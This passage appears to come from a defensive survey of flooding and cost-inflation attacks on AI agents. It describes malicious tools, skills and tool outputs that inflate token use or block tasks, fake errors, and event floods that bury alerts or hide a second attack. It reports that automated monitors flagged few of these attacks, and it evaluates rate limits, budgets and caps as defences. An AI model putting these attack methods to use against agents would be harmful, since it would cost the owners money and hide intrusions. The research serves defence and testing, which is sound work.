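Stick also overloaded the detection software. In March 2001, its author wrote on the Security Incidents mailing list that at about 250 alarms a second, Snort used all the processor's capacity and began to drop packets. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, built a similar tool that could set off nearly every alarm in the Snort rules they tested. They also described a slower attack, in which someone could set off the same false alarm until the staff learned to ignore it, then break in using the method that alarm was meant to detect. They demonstrated only the false alarms, and they couldn't say whether anyone was already using the technique.

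Snort's developers responded by checking whether a packet belonged to a real connection. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2008) reports that an attacker then had to send at least three packets per alarm and find a machine on the network that would reply. The check couldn't cover every case, because some real attacks need only one packet. An agent's harness can similarly confirm that an alert came from the monitoring system before the agent spends time on it.

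### Floods used as a distraction

In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker overwhelms a website or other service with junk traffic. The OCC (2012), which regulates US national banks, warned that fraudsters were using such attacks to distract bank staff while stealing from customers' accounts. Some attacks also kept customers from reporting the fraud. Tom's Guide's *DDoS Attacks Pulling Attention Away from Bank Cyberheists* reports a joint warning from the FBI and industry about a $200 toolkit for such attacks.

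Three days after the OCC's warning, thieves began moving more than $900,000 out of a California construction company's accounts. KrebsOnSecurity (2013) reports that the company's bank was soon hit by a denial-of-service attack, and a law enforcement source confirmed the timing. The bank might have missed the theft anyway, since the thieves also controlled a computer at the company and had blocked it from opening the bank's site.

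The closest precedent for flooding an agent that reads email is subscription bombing. *Week 6* (2026), a bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes victims who receive hundreds or thousands of newsletter confirmations within minutes. The flood hides one message, such as a security alert about a purchase the attacker has just made from the victim's account. Spam filters let many of the confirmations through because they come from legitimate companies.

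### Running up the bill

To run up an agent's costs, an attacker must control something the agent uses or reads, but doesn't need access to the model or the owner's account. In 2026, three groups of researchers measured how much such attacks raise costs.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replaced ordinary tools with malicious versions that gave the right result only after the agent had called them several times and sent them long messages. They tested six models on 464 simple requests in a simulator. On one set of requests, Mistral Large normally wrote 87 tokens per request, but wrote 57,255 with the malicious tools, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase for any model was 66 times. These ratios are high partly because the requests normally needed little text, and the researchers warn that results may differ in working agents and longer tasks.

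Dong and Lu (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tested a real agent, OpenClaw. Users can extend this open-source personal agent with skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts. An attacker could publish a malicious skill and wait for people to install it. The skill in the test required a pointless verification procedure before it returned a result. Depending on the model and settings, the agent processed 2.7 to 16.4 times as much input as in a comparable ordinary request. The cost per request rose from 2 cents to 29 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.8 cents to 2.3 cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

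These ratios are far below 658, probably for two reasons. An ordinary OpenClaw request already uses between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens, so the same amount of extra text raises the ratio less. The models also used shortcuts, such as writing a short script to do the pointless work. That kept their output small, but they still had to process the whole context again at every extra step.

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker even less access. In most tests, the attacker could change only the content that an approved remote tool returned. Of the 69 attack sessions the researchers could price, 51 cost more than 10 cents, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine normal sessions cost 2.5 cents, but the normal sessions used a different task, so the attack may not explain the whole difference.

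Such costs rise quickly because every tool output stays in the context. If the first prompt has P tokens and each of N model calls leads to a tool output of T tokens, the model processes

N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

tokens in total, not counting its own writing. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and outputs of 5,000, 20 calls add up to 970,000 tokens and 40 calls to 3.94 million. An attacker therefore gains most by keeping the agent busy for longer. When Zhang and colleagues compared attacks with normal sessions of the same length, four turns each, the attacks cost at most 1.31 times as much.

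### Why correct answers hide the attack

An owner who checks only the agent's answers would miss most of these attacks. On one of Zhou and colleagues' two sets of requests, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the long messages and still gave the correct answer in 96% of cases, and the other five models did so in 76% to 92%. With honest tools, Llama 3.3 70B was correct 98% of the time.

Automated monitors did no better. Zhou and colleagues tested two models trained to recognize unsafe content, and also asked each agent's own model to look for suspicious behaviour. None of the three methods flagged more than 3% of the attacks, although they often caught an older attack that made models work on irrelevant puzzles. The repeated tool calls looked like part of the task, and no single message was harmful.

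Each extra charge is also small. At the Gemini prices in the OpenClaw test, the attack would add only 27 cents to each request, though it would raise the daily bill for an agent handling 1,000 requests a day from $19 to $286. How much the user sees depends on the interface. A chat window may show every tool call, as Dong and Lu point out, while a terminal may show only short progress messages and a scheduled run may show nothing until someone reads the logs. They didn't test whether people notice.

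### Stopping useful work

The same kinds of access can keep an agent from finishing its task. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Bounded Autonomy*, where they attacked agents on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Qwen3.8-Flash normally completed 76% of the 127 tasks, but it completed 43% with up to four false timeout errors per task and 57% with up to four large blocks of irrelevant text per task. The false errors raised token use by only about a fifth, so an owner who monitored just the bill might not notice them.

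An attack that raises costs can also stop the work. In the most demanding version of the OpenClaw test, a request to Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $1.01, compared with 19 cents for an ordinary request, and never produced the expected result. A spending limit can cause this too, because the agent stops once the attacker has used up its budget. Other users may also be affected. While Zhou and colleagues' attack was running, other work on the same machine slowed by about half.

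Such weaknesses seem common. Zhang and colleagues cite the AgentDoS study, which found 36 flaws allowing resource exhaustion in 16 of 20 open-source agents. A missing retry limit can cause an endless loop by accident, and it is also an obvious target for an attacker.

An attacker could flood an agent by sending it events, without controlling any of its tools. If an agent can handle only five events a minute and its harness treats every email alike, five emails a minute would take up all its time. None of these studies tested this.

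### Burying an event or hiding a second attack

An attacker who wants to bury an event needs only a way to send messages to the agent or set off alerts that reach it. But nobody appears to have published a test in which irrelevant events alone made an agent miss a vital one. Froger and colleagues' noisy phone simulation comes close, although tool failures increased along with the spam. In the experiments with large batches, every item counted towards the answer, so none was a distraction.

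A related weakness appeared in Canale's simulated company, where a flood of harmless new programs hid attacks that used malicious ones. An attacker could try to cause such a flood deliberately, much as Patton and colleagues proposed in 2001. But the weakness was in ordinary software that scored the events, so this isn't evidence about how a language model handles a flood.

An agent might resist subscription bombing better than a person, because it can read a thousand newsletter confirmations without getting tired and a simple rule could set most of them aside. An attacker would probably do better with decoys that resemble the hidden message, since Chroma found that similar but wrong sentences lower a model's accuracy. A test could hide one real payment alert among 1,000 newsletters in some runs and among 1,000 harmless payment notices in others. Both floods should arrive at the same rate,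 the agent should have the same tools in every run, and some runs should have no flood.

A flood only has to keep the agent busy to hide a second attack. Agents that review security alerts are a likely target, because outsiders can set off those alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) explains how mistakes in either direction would help the attacker. An alert that the agent wrongly closes may get no further review, while harmless alerts that it passes on take up the analysts' time. The bank cases show that criminals consider this kind of distraction worthwhile against people, and it could plausibly work against agents too, but this is untested.

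### Limits for each source and reserved places

A limit on the total number of events protects the agent's time, but it can help an attacker crowd out genuine events. Suppose the harness lets through four events a minute. Three genuine systems each send one event a minute, and an attacker sends 97 from a single address. If the harness picks four of the 100 at random, each genuine event has a 4% chance of getting through, so only about 7 of the 180 genuine events in an hour would reach the agent.

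If the harness also accepts no more than one event a minute from each source, the attacker gets one place and all three genuine events get through. The attacker can respond by using more addresses.

| Fake sources, each sending at least one event a minute | Events competing for four places | Genuine events that get through in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 180 of 180 |
| 5 | 8 | 90 |
| 17 | 20 | 36 |
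| 97 | 100 | 7 |

The per-source limit makes no difference against 97 fake sources. An attacker may have that many, since Stick used random addresses and subscription bombing uses real websites as senders.

If three of the four places were reserved for urgent events from the genuine systems, no number of fake sources could crowd those events out. The harness has to recognize these systems by something an outsider can't copy, such as a secret key, because anyone can put a familiar name in an email. Each trusted system still needs its own limit in case an attacker takes it over. The fourth place is open to everyone else, so a new customer's email would have to compete with all the fake ones. The harness should keep the overflow for later sorting, as it does with other work it postpones. The limits should also count tokens, since a single event can contain enough text to fill the context.

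Limits for each type of event can help when the addresses keep changing. Tedesco and Aickelin gave each recognized step of an attack, and each remaining detection rule, an allowance of two alerts a second. Unused allowance accumulated up to 20 alerts, so a short burst could pass. The system counted any alerts beyond the allowance but did not pass them on. On a recorded flood, this cut 300,741 alerts to 696. One type of alert couldn't use up another's allowance, whereas a single overall limit might have dropped an important alert.

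That flood was an easy case because it repeated the same kind of packet, and Tedesco and Aickelin don't report whether a real attack hidden in it would have stayed visible. Stick triggered randomly chosen alarms. Spread evenly over the roughly 1,600 rules in Tedesco and Aickelin's test, its 250 alarms a second would trigger each rule about once every six seconds. That is far below the allowance, so nearly all would have got through.

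### Caps and alerts on unusual cost

Zhou and colleagues tried capping the number of tokens or tool calls in a session. The caps limited the cost but seldom stopped the attack, which tended to use up whatever the cap allowed. A cap is still worth having, because the owner then knows the most they can lose in one session.

Zhang and colleagues combined four limits, on the length of the prompt, its growth from one step to the next, the number of tool calls and the total cost. The harness checked them before each new call to the model. The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed, at each of three levels of strictness. The growth check was the most useful early warning, and at the middle level it raised false alarms in 2 of 1,050 normal runs. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also constructed seven attacks, most of them designed to avoid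 the growth check. The limits stopped all seven, and the most expensive had cost about 11 cents by the time it was stopped.

Limits this tight also stop legitimate work. The middle setting's cap on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. In another test, a 10-cent cost limit stopped 9 of 24 long tasks, each after nine of its ten steps. When software could raise the limit to 13 or 16 cents after confirming progress, 22 of the 24 tasks finished, compared with 13 under the fixed limit. The extra money alone might explain the improvement. An owner should base the cap on the most expensive normal tasks, because one based on the average would interrupt many legitimate tasks.

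Alerts on unusual cost can catch attacks that leave the answers correct. The harness could record the usual cost of a request for each tool and warn the owner when a request costs several times more. It should also watch for a rise in tool errors, because the false timeouts barely changed the cost. Automated monitors have limited capacity too, so a large enough flood could overload them along with the agent.

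The owner can't count on the tools to provide these limits. Zhang and colleagues audited the code of 95 public MCP projects and found that only 17 had any of the four kinds of limit. One project limited cost. When the researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit, they replied that the application running the agent is responsible for controlling what returns to the model's context.

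### Bounded Autonomy, a defence tested on agents

Chen and colleagues built and tested a defence that uses ordinary software outside the agent to control its token budget. The software divides each task into fixed steps and gives each step a single budget, based on what normal runs have needed. Retrying a step doesn't renew its budget. The next step starts only when the business's records show that the current one is complete, so a malicious tool can't get past the check by reporting success. The software keeps a tenth of the total budget for recovering from interruptions and allows at most three recovery attempts per task.

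The defence had little effect on normal tasks overall. Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of them with or without it, and used 0.2% more tokens with it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 86% with the defence and 83% without it, and used 1.4% fewer tokens with it. The effect on completion varied more by kind of task, from 5 percentage points worse to 10 better, but each kind had 45 tasks or fewer, so chance could explain these differences.

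Protection depended heavily on the attack. These are the results for Qwen3.8-Flash at the strongest level of each one:

| Attack | Tokens per task, undefended | Tokens per task, defended | Effect of the defence on tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One oversized tool output | 913,000 | 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Repeated blocks of irrelevant text | 275,000 | 213,000 | 14 points lower (43% against 57%) |
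| Repeated false errors | 218,000 | 207,000 | 5 points higher (48% against 43%) |

The defence saved 23% of the tokens against repeated blocks of text, but the agent finished about 18 fewer of the 127 tasks. An owner who cares more about completing tasks than saving money might reasonably leave it off in that case.

Averaged over all levels of each attack, the defended agent completed 55% to 64% of its tasks with the recovery budget and only 21% to 31% without it. A strict budget with no provision for recovery can therefore cause many of the failures an attacker wants.

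The defence also needs tasks that someone can divide into steps in advance, and trustworthy records that show when each step is complete. Refunds and bookings meet these conditions better than an open-ended investigation of a server failure. The attacks followed fixed scripts and didn't adapt to the budgets. They also came through tool outputs, errors and added text, so the results don't show how the defence would handle a flood of incoming events.
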